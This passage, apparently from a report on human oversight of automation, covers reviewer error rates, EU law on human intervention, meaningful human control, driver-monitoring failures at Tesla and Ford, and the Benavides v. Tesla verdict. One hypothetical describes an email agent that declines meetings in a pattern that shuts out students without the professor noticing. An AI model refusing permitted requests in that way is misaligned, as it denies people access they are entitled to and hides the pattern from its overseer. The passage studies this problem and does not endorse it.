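A reviewer who improves a poor system can make a good one worse. Review reduces errors only if *e* is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 3.8% with these numbers. A company that adds a reviewer while its software is poor should therefore check after each improvement whether review still reduces errors. The reviewer may also become less effective, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer.

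The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they seldom are. In 10,000 outputs with a 1% error rate, this reviewer would correct 50 errors and add 198. Review would still be worthwhile if each corrected error was, on average, more than about four times as harmful as each new one. That is true for a doctor who stops 50 dangerous doses but makes 198 unnecessary phone calls. It may not be true for a driver, because taking the wheel from a car that was driving safely may cause a crash as bad as those the driver prevents.

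Reviewing only the doubtful cases can also help. Suppose the software flags the 1,000 outputs most in doubt, and these contain 80 of the 100 errors. A reviewer who checked only those would correct 40 errors and introduce about 18, lowering the overall error rate from 1% to about 0.8%. This works only if the software can identify the doubtful cases, and an LLM's fluent text may give no sign that it is doubtful.

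### People and machines together

The formula doesn't show how often real people help. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they were right 90% of the time. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they were right only 69% of the time. People who were better at the task also seemed to be better at knowing when to trust the AI.

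Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most used systems far weaker than today's LLMs. Newer medical results fit the pattern. In the diagnostic trial described earlier, GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors who were using it. Other trials found that AI improved doctors' decisions, but they compared those doctors with unaided colleagues rather than with the AI alone, so they don't show that the doctors improved on the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combining humans and AI worked better for creating content than for making decisions, so a combination that does worse on a yes-or-no judgement may not do worse at drafting a letter.

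As AI systems overtake specialists, a reviewer's own answer can be wrong. Suppose a physicist checks an AI's calculation against her own solution, and the two disagree because she has made a mistake. If she changes the AI's answer to match hers, she adds an error. Solving the problem independently is still useful, because she can look for the mistake where the two solutions differ. But that might take her a day, and a colleague who only reads the AI's answer for ten minutes isn't providing the same check.

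### A formal account of the loop

How much a reviewer can contribute also depends on when the software lets her act. Chiodo and colleagues describe this using an "oracle machine", a theoretical computer that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a person. They call a question a "real query" if the answer could change the final output, and they don't count stopping the machine as a change.

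| Set-up | Real queries | Match in the theory of computation |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None, though the person can stop the run | A total function: the software alone fixes an output for every input |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end, and the person's answer is the output | A many-one reduction |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit set in advance | A Turing reduction |

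A reduction solves one problem using answers to another. In a many-one reduction, the machine turns its problem into a single question and returns the answer unchanged. In a Turing reduction, it can submit multiple questions and base each new one on earlier answers. The route planner described earlier can work in all three ways.

With the same person available, involved interaction (a Turing reduction) can solve more problems than endpoint action (a many-one reduction). Chiodo and colleagues therefore prefer involved interaction, which also gives the person more chances to notice a mistake before it reaches the output. They want the law to require at least endpoint action in high-stakes uses.

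The mathematics does not account for human limits, as they acknowledge. In theory, answering 20 yes-or-no questions is equivalent to making one choice from a list of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, options. A driver could answer the questions in two minutes but could not realistically read the list.

Even a real query to a human may not produce a useful answer. When Notre-Dame caught fire in April 2019, the alarm system sent the monitoring office a message that gave no exact location. The employee on duty was on his third day of work, and the guard he sent to check climbed to the attic of the wrong building. Over 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade. Chiodo and colleagues class this as endpoint action because the system left the final step to people. The response failed because nobody had given those people the information, training or time they needed.

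### Testing the claimed trade-off

Chiodo and colleagues also claim an unavoidable trade-off between explaining how a system reached a result and attributing responsibility for it. In involved interaction, the person's answers change what the software does next, and the software's questions change how the person thinks. After 40 exchanges about a loan, it may be impossible to tell whose contribution led to the loan being refused. Responsibility is easier to attribute with endpoint action, because the person made one visible choice.

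The argument doesn't establish this trade-off, because the paper uses "explainability" in two senses. It first says that frequent questions make the process easier to follow, since the software has to present its intermediate steps in terms a person can understand. Later it says that frequent questions make the process less predictable, equates predictability with explainability, and concludes that explanations get worse. But if explanations get worse and responsibility also becomes harder to attribute, these are two drawbacks of giving the person more influence, not a trade-off between them.

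Their first sense produces a tension between following the process at the time and attributing responsibility afterwards, but good records can reduce it. A list of the moves in a chess game shows where White lost the queen, even though nobody could have predicted the game. An oracle machine is deterministic once the person's answers are fixed, so an investigator with a record of the answers could replay the run exactly. With an LLM, the investigator would also need the model's side of the conversation. Suppose a doctor and an LLM exchange 20 messages about a treatment plan that ends with a tenfold overdose. The record might show that the model introduced the wrong dose in its sixth message and that the doctor copied it into her next one.

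Chiodo and colleagues reply that even a full log may not show how much each contribution mattered. This log can't show what the doctor would have written if the model had given the right dose. But the same problem arises when two doctors write a plan together, and investigators can still ask who introduced the error and who should have caught it.

Endpoint action can also make responsibility look clearer than it is. The person who clicked "approve" is easy to find, but she may have had little information and no time. Chiodo and colleagues warn courts against making her a scapegoat, and suggest learning from British asbestos cases. Some workers had breathed in asbestos at several firms, and doctors couldn't tell which exposure had caused their cancer. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. Parliament soon let victims of that cancer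 recover the full amount from any one employer. Under either rule, victims can be compensated without first establishing which employer caused the cancer.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right covers only decisions that use personal data, with exceptions for those that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Green objects that this relies on people who have already been harmed to ask for help, and many won't know they can.

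The article doesn't define how much a person must do for a decision to stop being "solely" automated. Official guidance from 2018 requires more than "a token gesture" and expects the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores for lenders. The court held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it, even though a person at the lender appeared to make the final decision. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, a clerk who considers only the score is doing trivial monitoring rather than endpoint action, because software could do the same job.

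The EU's AI Act takes a different approach and regulates how companies build the system. It applies to "high-risk" uses, which include deciding who gets credit, a job or public benefits. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

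- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output; and
- stop it safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this for policing and border control. If both people had the error rates of the illustrative reviewer above and made mistakes independently, the second check would cut the share of false matches accepted from 50% to 25% and raise the share of true matches rejected from 2% to about 4%. In practice, two people comparing the same pair of similar faces will often make the same mistake.

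Article 14 does not require anyone to show that overseers actually catch errors. Its requirement for awareness of automation bias looks especially weak, because physicians in Pakistan followed wrong advice even after 20 hours of AI training. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and so does too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Crootof and colleagues complained that the 2021 draft made nobody responsible for the person and machine together. Article 26 of the final Act partly addresses this complaint by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

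None of these duties applies yet. Article 14 was due to apply to uses such as credit and benefits on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, mainly because the technical standards were late. The new law entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for those uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval rules, so Article 14 won't apply directly to robotaxis.

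The change left the wording of Article 14 alone but weakened a related duty. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support their learning. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly delay its requirements. If a benefits agency uses an LLM to help decide a claim and the official merely passes on the software's refusal, the claimant may be able to invoke Article 22. But until December 2027, Article 14 doesn't oblige anyone to build the software so that the official could do more than pass on its answer.

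## Meaningful human control and human-centred design

### Tracking and tracing

An official who can only forward the software's answer takes part in the process without controlling it. Diplomats and campaigners faced the same problem in the debate on autonomous weapons. By the mid-2010s many governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, a phrase promoted by the campaign group Article 36, but few could say what it required. They clearly wanted more than a soldier in the loop who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

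Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, defined meaningful human control with two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. They adapted these from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. The "system" includes the people who operate it as well as the machine. The test, which comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, has two parts:

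- if the reason were present, the system would act on it; and
- if the reason were absent, the system would not act that way.

A self-driving car should brake for a child in the road, and it should not brake hard when the road is empty. Good results in familiar conditions don't prove that a system is responding to the right thing. In a well-known example, software sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow.

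The reasons a system tracks can be those of people other than its operator. A car that will not break the speed limit may track the lawmakers' reasons even when the driver wants to go faster.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to know, or be in a position to know, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think the commander is responsible for its use. The commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. No one meets both requirements, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though nobody intends any harm.

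A system can meet both conditions and still be used for evil. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control of it and is to blame for what it does.

### Four cases

In February 2024 a Ford running BlueCruise, a hands-free level 2 system, hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), above 65 mph Ford's cruise control ignores stationary vehicles, because at long range the software might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and brake unnecessarily. The emergency braking, a separate system, didn't react either. The Ford's driver was looking mostly at the navigation screen. He was present and could have braked at any moment, but tracking failed because neither he nor the car responded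 to the Honda.

Tracing is doubtful too. Ford knew about the 65 mph limit, but the owner's manual doesn't specifically mention it. If the engineers expected the driver to handle stopped cars, and the driver assumed the car would, they were in the same position as the programmers and the commander.

During most of a robotaxi ride, nobody intervenes. The car still slows for a cyclist and keeps going when the lane is clear, so it tracks reasons from traffic law and ordinary care. Tracing depends less on the remote worker, who may see a scene for only a few seconds, than on the engineers and managers who know the car's limits and decide where it may drive. If they also expect to answer for its crashes, the car can be under meaningful human control even when nobody intervenes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a city can increase control by changing the road. For example, separate lanes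 could keep cyclists away from a car that handles them badly.

Control can also be partial. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars tracked the reason to be careful at dark traffic lights but not the reason to keep junctions clear.

Suppose an LLM drafts a discharge letter that prescribes penicillin, and a doctor signs it after 20 seconds. If the letter would have gone out unchanged even if the patient's chart had listed a penicillin allergy, neither the doctor nor the software was responding to that reason against prescribing it. The tracking condition is then not met. Her signature may show that she accepts responsibility, but the second condition also requires her to know how often the software overlooks an allergy. The same doctor might meet both conditions if she had four minutes for the letter and the allergy list beside the draft.

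For an LLM agent that works without review, control has to come from what people do before and after it acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical professor whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. In one week it declines many meetings, each for a good reason such as a full diary. Most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The professor cares a great deal about supervising students, but she wouldn't notice this pattern by checking one refusal at a time.

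The example relies on a distinction between immediate reasons, such as a full diary or a braking car ahead, and the plans and values behind them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed this distinction in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* for cars such as Teslas with Autopilot. A system may respond well to immediate reasons but ignore the plans and values. For instance, a car could handle every junction correctly and still go against the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

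Baum and colleagues want the professor to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. In it she would state the agent's purposes, what it may not do, what it should weigh in unclear cases, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She would later inspect what the agent did and revise the agenda. This gives her control only if changing the agenda changes the agent's behaviour. She can test that by adding a line about students and checking whether the agent's refusals change. Baum and colleagues make a philosophical proposal and report no experiment. A busy professor may also inspect the agent's work as carelessly as she would have approved its emails, although reading a weekly summary of refusals is at least a task a person can do.

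### Two objections

The definition requires a system to respond sufficiently to the relevant reasons, but doesn't say which reasons are relevant or how much response is sufficient, so an auditor can't measure whether a system meets it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who disagree about norms may also disagree about whether a system is under control, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also notes that tracking "is not value neutral".

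Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also finds an ambiguity in the account. According to Baum and colleagues, he distinguishes the considerations that happen to move a person from the reasons that really count, and argues that a system must track the second kind. In Philadelphia in March 2024, for example, a driver was using Ford's BlueCruise at 72 mph in a roadworks zone with a 45 mph limit when the car hit two stopped vehicles and killed both their drivers. Ford let drivers use BlueCruise without the feature that reads speed limits, and even that feature allowed speeds up to 20 mph over the limit. The car was responding to the driver's wish to go fast rather than to the reasons for the lower limit, so an auditor needs to know which kind of reason to test.

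Regulators could make tracking auditable by listing specific reasons a system must respond to and setting a pass mark for each. They might require a car to detect a stopped vehicle at 70 mph at night in 99 of 100 trials, and to brake without cause no more than once in a set number of miles. Engineers can test both requirements. Choosing the reasons and pass marks is still a political decision, because stricter braking requirements may cause more false alarms, but lawmakers make similar choices when they set speed limits.

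Because tracing requires only one suitable person, a company could set someone up to meet the condition. It might send a safety driver on a course about the software's faults and have her sign a form accepting responsibility. She would then understand the car and her own moral position, but she couldn't change the software or insist on a second operator. The company would have created a moral crumple zone while claiming to have meaningful human control.

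Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reject this, because they say tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. They also describe how responsibility can move away from the operator. A pilot should check before a flight that the cockpit will let him do his duty, but if he could not have found a fault, responsibility may trace back to the designers. However, their formal condition mentions only understanding. *Meaningful human control* (2021) adds the requirement that a person's responsibility match her ability and authority to control the system. Under this requirement, the safety driver could be responsible for watching the road but not for the software or the staffing.

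The worry also applies to agents. Baum and colleagues apply Kiener's idea of answerability without fault to the professor because she could have taken precautions. They separate mistakes in writing the agenda from failures to translate it into software, follow it or inspect the results, and these can be traced to different people. In practice, the professor will be much easier to find than the developer.

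### What human-centred design means

Whether anyone can meet these conditions depends partly on how the product works. ISO 9241-210, an international standard last revised in 2019, defines human-centred design as an approach that aims to make interactive systems more usable by focusing on how people use them and applying knowledge from human factors. Designers study the users, their tasks and their surroundings, then state what the users need. They produce a design and test it against those needs, repeating the steps until the design meets them. The standard uses "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" because a design also affects people who never use the product, such as a pedestrian in front of a car.

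The standard treats usability as a matter of effectiveness and efficiency as well as satisfaction, for particular people with particular goals, so making a product pleasant is not enough. A driver may love a car that never reminds him to pay attention and still hit a stopped vehicle. Fortune (2026) reports that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called hands-free systems convenient but said they don't improve safety, because drivers rely on them too much and look at their phones. Similarly, a chatbot that answers every question confidently is more agreeable than one that sometimes says it can't tell.

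ISO 9241-210 describes a design process but sets no safety target. A carmaker could follow every step, find that a third of its drivers look away from the road, and still sell the car without breaking the standard.

### High automation with high human control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued that automation and human control are separate dimensions and that good design can raise both. He rejected the view, held by many engineers and encouraged by SAE's levels, that automation is a single scale on which the person loses control as the machine gains it. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer chooses the subject, framing and moment, and can look at the picture and try again. Shneiderman accepts that some devices, such as airbags, must act without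 waiting for a person.

Evidence from driving partly supports him. With automatic emergency braking, the driver keeps full control until a crash is close, and the software brakes only when she has failed to. For steering, the systems from rival carmakers that NHTSA tested gave drivers more control than Tesla's Autopilot without automating less. A driver could nudge the car around a pothole, and the software would resume steering afterwards. Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched its own steering off if the driver overcame the resistance. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

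Shneiderman's claim works less well for level 2 as a whole. The driver can override everything the software does, so she formally has high control, but long stretches with nothing to do make her worse at using it. The photographer doesn't have this problem, because he acts before every picture and a bad one does him no harm. In a robotaxi the passenger chooses little besides the destination, while the company decides how fast the car drives, which routes it takes and in what weather it may run. High automation is therefore compatible with high human control when people make decisions that suit them, such as where a car may operate, but not when a person has to keep watching for mistakes in something the software nearly always does well.

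### Driver monitoring and the Autopilot recall

Carmakers have tried to solve this problem by monitoring the driver. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-documented test of this approach. NHTSA's investigators reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly on. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these crashes, the investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

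| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 82% of the crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, even though the drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their engagement. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks with software that would run almost anywhere. The figures show that the monitoring often failed to keep a driver ready. They can't show that Autopilot made crashes more frequent, because the investigators had no comparable set of crashes in manually driven cars.

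In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to change their software. The update enlarged the warnings on some models and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored warnings. It also tightened the checks when drivers first switched Autopilot on and when they approached traffic lights or stop signs off the highway. Tesla also offered a simpler way to switch Autopilot on. If drivers used it, turning the wheel too hard would switch off all of Autopilot's functions at once. This was meant to prevent mode confusion, in which drivers are unsure whether the car is still steering.

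Four months later, after 20 crashes in updated cars, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether the changes were enough. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that choice. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) told Tesla that agency testers had covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. While driving, the testers could also change how the system was switched on.

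Nobody had yet compared the twenty crashes with the miles driven, so they don't prove that the recall failed. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but installing the update doesn't prove that it worked. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. The videos suggest that some drivers can still get past the safeguards, but they don't show how many do. NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's more capable level 2 system, Full Self-Driving. In correspondence about it, the agency raised the concern that one function might encourage drowsy drivers to switch the system on.

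Ford's system tracked the driver's eyes with a camera instead of relying on his hands, but it also failed to detect distraction, for different reasons. It warned drivers after they looked away for five seconds, during which a car at 75 mph travels 550 feet, but any glance at the road reset the timer. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver spent four seconds looking at the screen and one second looking at the road, in three glances of at most 0.4 seconds each. The software classified him as attentive throughout. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators recreated her position with another driver and found that the system misclassified looking at the phone as looking at the road.

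The San Antonio driver had received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. He must have looked up each time, since that was how to end the warning, and then looked away again. A third warning might have had the same result. The software needed to recognise the pattern and respond more strongly, for instance by slowing the car. The NTSB recommended that Ford add up short glances over a longer period, as the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP already requires for its top ratings. According to Shepardson, however, Homendy said both crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise.

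The EU has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026, but the United States has no minimum standard for driver monitoring.

### Designs that help people check advice

Warnings also compete for a doctor's attention, and if software interrupts her for every possible drug interaction, she learns to dismiss them. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a hospital that graded its alerts by danger with one that displayed them all in the same way. Doctors at the first hospital complied with 29% of alerts, against 10% at the second. For the most dangerous combinations, compliance was 100% and 34%, but the graded system blocked those orders, so doctors had no choice.

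Blocking a prescription can delay treatment that a patient needs. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of an alert that nearly blocked doctors from prescribing a common antibiotic with the blood thinner warfarin. Doctors changed course after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group, but the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed necessary treatment for four patients. An LLM that drafts prescriptions could similarly grade its alerts by severity, blocking a tenfold overdose but only displaying a note for a mild interaction, as long as doctors could quickly override the block.

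Even the best alert is little use to someone with too much to check. In medical laboratories, US rules limit this load by allowing a technician to examine at most 100 cervical smear slides a day, but they count a slide as half if software has picked out the areas to look at. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) found that technicians using such software became significantly less accurate when they examined more than 100 slides a day, even though the rules allowed them to do so. A clinic could set a similar limit on how many LLM-drafted letters a doctor checks by planting errors and finding the pace at which doctors start to miss them. It would then have to pay for more doctors or send fewer letters.

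Software can also help people decide when to pay closer attention. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) put 59 people in a driving simulator and gave some of them a display of the car's confidence in its own driving. Those who saw the display took over faster when necessary, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. For language models, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an LLM. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. They still accepted some wrong answers, and such phrases help only if the model uses them for the answers that are more likely to be wrong, rather than for every answer.

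Links to sources are useful for a similar reason. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that participants relied less on an LLM's wrong answers when it provided sources. Explanations alone made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. But a source helps only if it supports the claim. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) checked four AI search engines and found that about a quarter of the citations didn't fully support the sentences they accompanied. Newer products probably do better. A case name alone might only reassure a lawyer, but a link that opens at the relevant paragraph would let them catch a misdescribed case in a minute.

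Some designs make people think before they see an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to commit to an answer first, some had to wait for the advice, and others saw it only if they asked. Together these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, which is a good reason not to judge human-centred design by satisfaction alone. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy mental effort than to people who don't.

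Deciding before seeing the software's answer takes time, so nobody could sensibly require it for every task. A doctor who had to write her own version of 40 routine replies would gain nothing from the software's drafts. She could more reasonably enter a dose herself before seeing the software's figure, and look again only if the two differ.

### Aviation as a precedent

Critics who say the makers of automated systems neglect design often point to aviation. In the Second World War, American bomber pilots kept retracting their wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls looked and felt the same. He put a small wheel on the wheel control and a wedge on the flap control, and the mistake largely disappeared. Aviation rules still prescribe those shapes. Airlines later trained crews to challenge each other's mistakes,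 and since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own errors to a confidential system run by NASA.

Aviation has also learned to decide in advance when a person should give way to a machine. In 2002 two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in Germany. One crew received an instruction to climb from the collision-avoidance system and an instruction to descend from an air traffic controller. They followed the controller, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. International rules now state clearly that pilots should follow the system in such a conflict. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airline killed more than one person. Better engines, weather forecasts and maintenance explain part of this record, so it can't be used to measure how much human-centred design contributed.

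Aviation has decades of human factors research, but it has had serious design failures too. Boeing gave the 737 MAX software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. After two crashes killed 346 people, the NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing hadn't tested that assumption with all the alarms the fault would set off.

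The comparison with aviation is also imperfect because airline pilots train on each type of aircraft, return regularly to a simulator and usually fly with a colleague. Car buyers do none of this and have far less time to react. Copying cockpit designs therefore wouldn't be enough, and cars need designs that require less of drivers.

The charge of neglect is strongest against driver assistance. Tesla's rivals had shown that stronger monitoring was possible, but their systems also needed improvement. In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 level 2 systems and found 11 poor and none good. Drivers' misuse was foreseeable after years of similar crashes. Still, Ford made a deliberate compromise when it designed its system to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed, since sudden braking for a bridge could also kill someone. And the Philadelphia driver was drunk, speeding and probably using a phone,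 which no monitoring system now on sale would have been certain to prevent.

Robotaxi companies have a better defence because they removed the job that people did badly, although Waymo gave too little thought to what its remote staff could handle in a power cut. With language models, the organisation that buys the tool is often at fault. A developer can add sources and warnings, but the hospital decides whether a doctor has 45 seconds or four minutes to use them. Carmakers and hospitals can test human oversight without waiting for a new theory of control. A carmaker could lend a new system to ordinary drivers for a month, then bring them to a test track and count how many brake in time for a stopped car.

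## Who is liable when an automated vehicle crashes

A carmaker has more reason to run such a test if it will have to pay when drivers fail to brake. Whether it has to pay depends largely on how much of the driving its software had taken over.

### How liability moves with automation

After an ordinary crash, the injured person claims against the driver at fault, and that driver's insurer usually pays. A robotaxi has no driver to claim against, so the company that built or runs it becomes the obvious defendant. *Self driving cars and the chilling effect of liability law* (2015) anticipated this shift in liability and warned that it might make manufacturers hesitate to sell self-driving cars.

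At level 3, liability can shift during a single trip. While the system is driving, the person is allowed to look away, so it would be hard to call her negligent for reading. Once the car has signalled her to take over and she has had time to respond, she is the driver again. Lawyers may have to work out whether she or the system was driving in a particular second.

Liability is most contested at Level 2, where there are good arguments against both the driver and the manufacturer. The driver had a duty to watch the road and didn't. But the manufacturer sold a system that worked well enough for drivers to stop watching, and it could have foreseen that they would. Injured people therefore often sue both. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) describes a suit against Tesla and a driver whose Model 3 crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old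 woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. That makes the case against Tesla harder than if Autopilot had been controlling the car's speed.

In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. *Benavides v. Tesla* differed because the woman who died was a bystander.

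### The crash on Card Sound Road

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from Boca Raton to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, while talking on the phone to an airline. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 62. Then he dropped the phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

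The main pretrial ruling, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), sets out the evidence. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not brake or give an audible warning. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance the car would cover in 11 seconds at 62 mph.

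The car's records show that McGee received 23 "strikeouts" in three months, meaning that Autopilot shut off each time because he had ignored its warnings. He often got around this by pulling over, shifting into park and then back into drive. On the day of the crash he had already received one strikeout and was one chime away from another. The records show that McGee was persistently careless, but also that Tesla had recorded his misuse and had not stopped it.

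### Design, marketing and cause

Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon blamed three features of the design. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads that its manual ruled out. It monitored their attention by checking for hands on the wheel instead of using a camera. The automatic brakes did not respond to obstacles outside the car's lane. Missy Cummings, the critic of automation whose five lessons appeared earlier, was one of the two experts who supported these claims.

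Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in an intended or foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. Under either test, the injured person needs expert evidence and must show that the defect was a substantial cause of the harm.

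Tesla's marketing played a less direct role than news coverage suggested. A Tesla commercial claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", but there was no evidence that McGee had seen it, and he didn't think Elon Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car. Cummings conceded that she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said. But she let the jury consider whether Tesla's warnings were adequate. A manufacturer need not warn of an obvious danger, and after such advertising it was arguable whether the danger of relying on Autopilot was obvious. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

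Tesla's best argument was that Autopilot did not cause the crash. McGee admitted that nothing had prevented him from avoiding it. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that other drivers run the same stop sign without Autopilot, and that keeping Autopilot off that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, because none would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator.

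Bloom answered that an injury can have more than one legal cause. The jury could find that the design had made McGee complacent long before he reached for the phone. This argument is more convincing for driver monitoring than for the brakes. One expert thought that a longer lockout after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. If McGee had been locked out of Autopilot, he would at least have known that he had to steer, though he might still have reached for the phone on the floor.

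### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla. It valued the harm at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that $19.5 million of this was awarded to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others, so Tesla's total was about $243 million. McGee had already settled with both plaintiffs. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Fortune (2025).

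Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. On July 9 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a joint brief supporting Tesla, quoted in Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They asked the court to rule for Tesla, order a new trial, or at least remove or reduce the punitive damages. Business groups and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed briefs supporting Tesla that day. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

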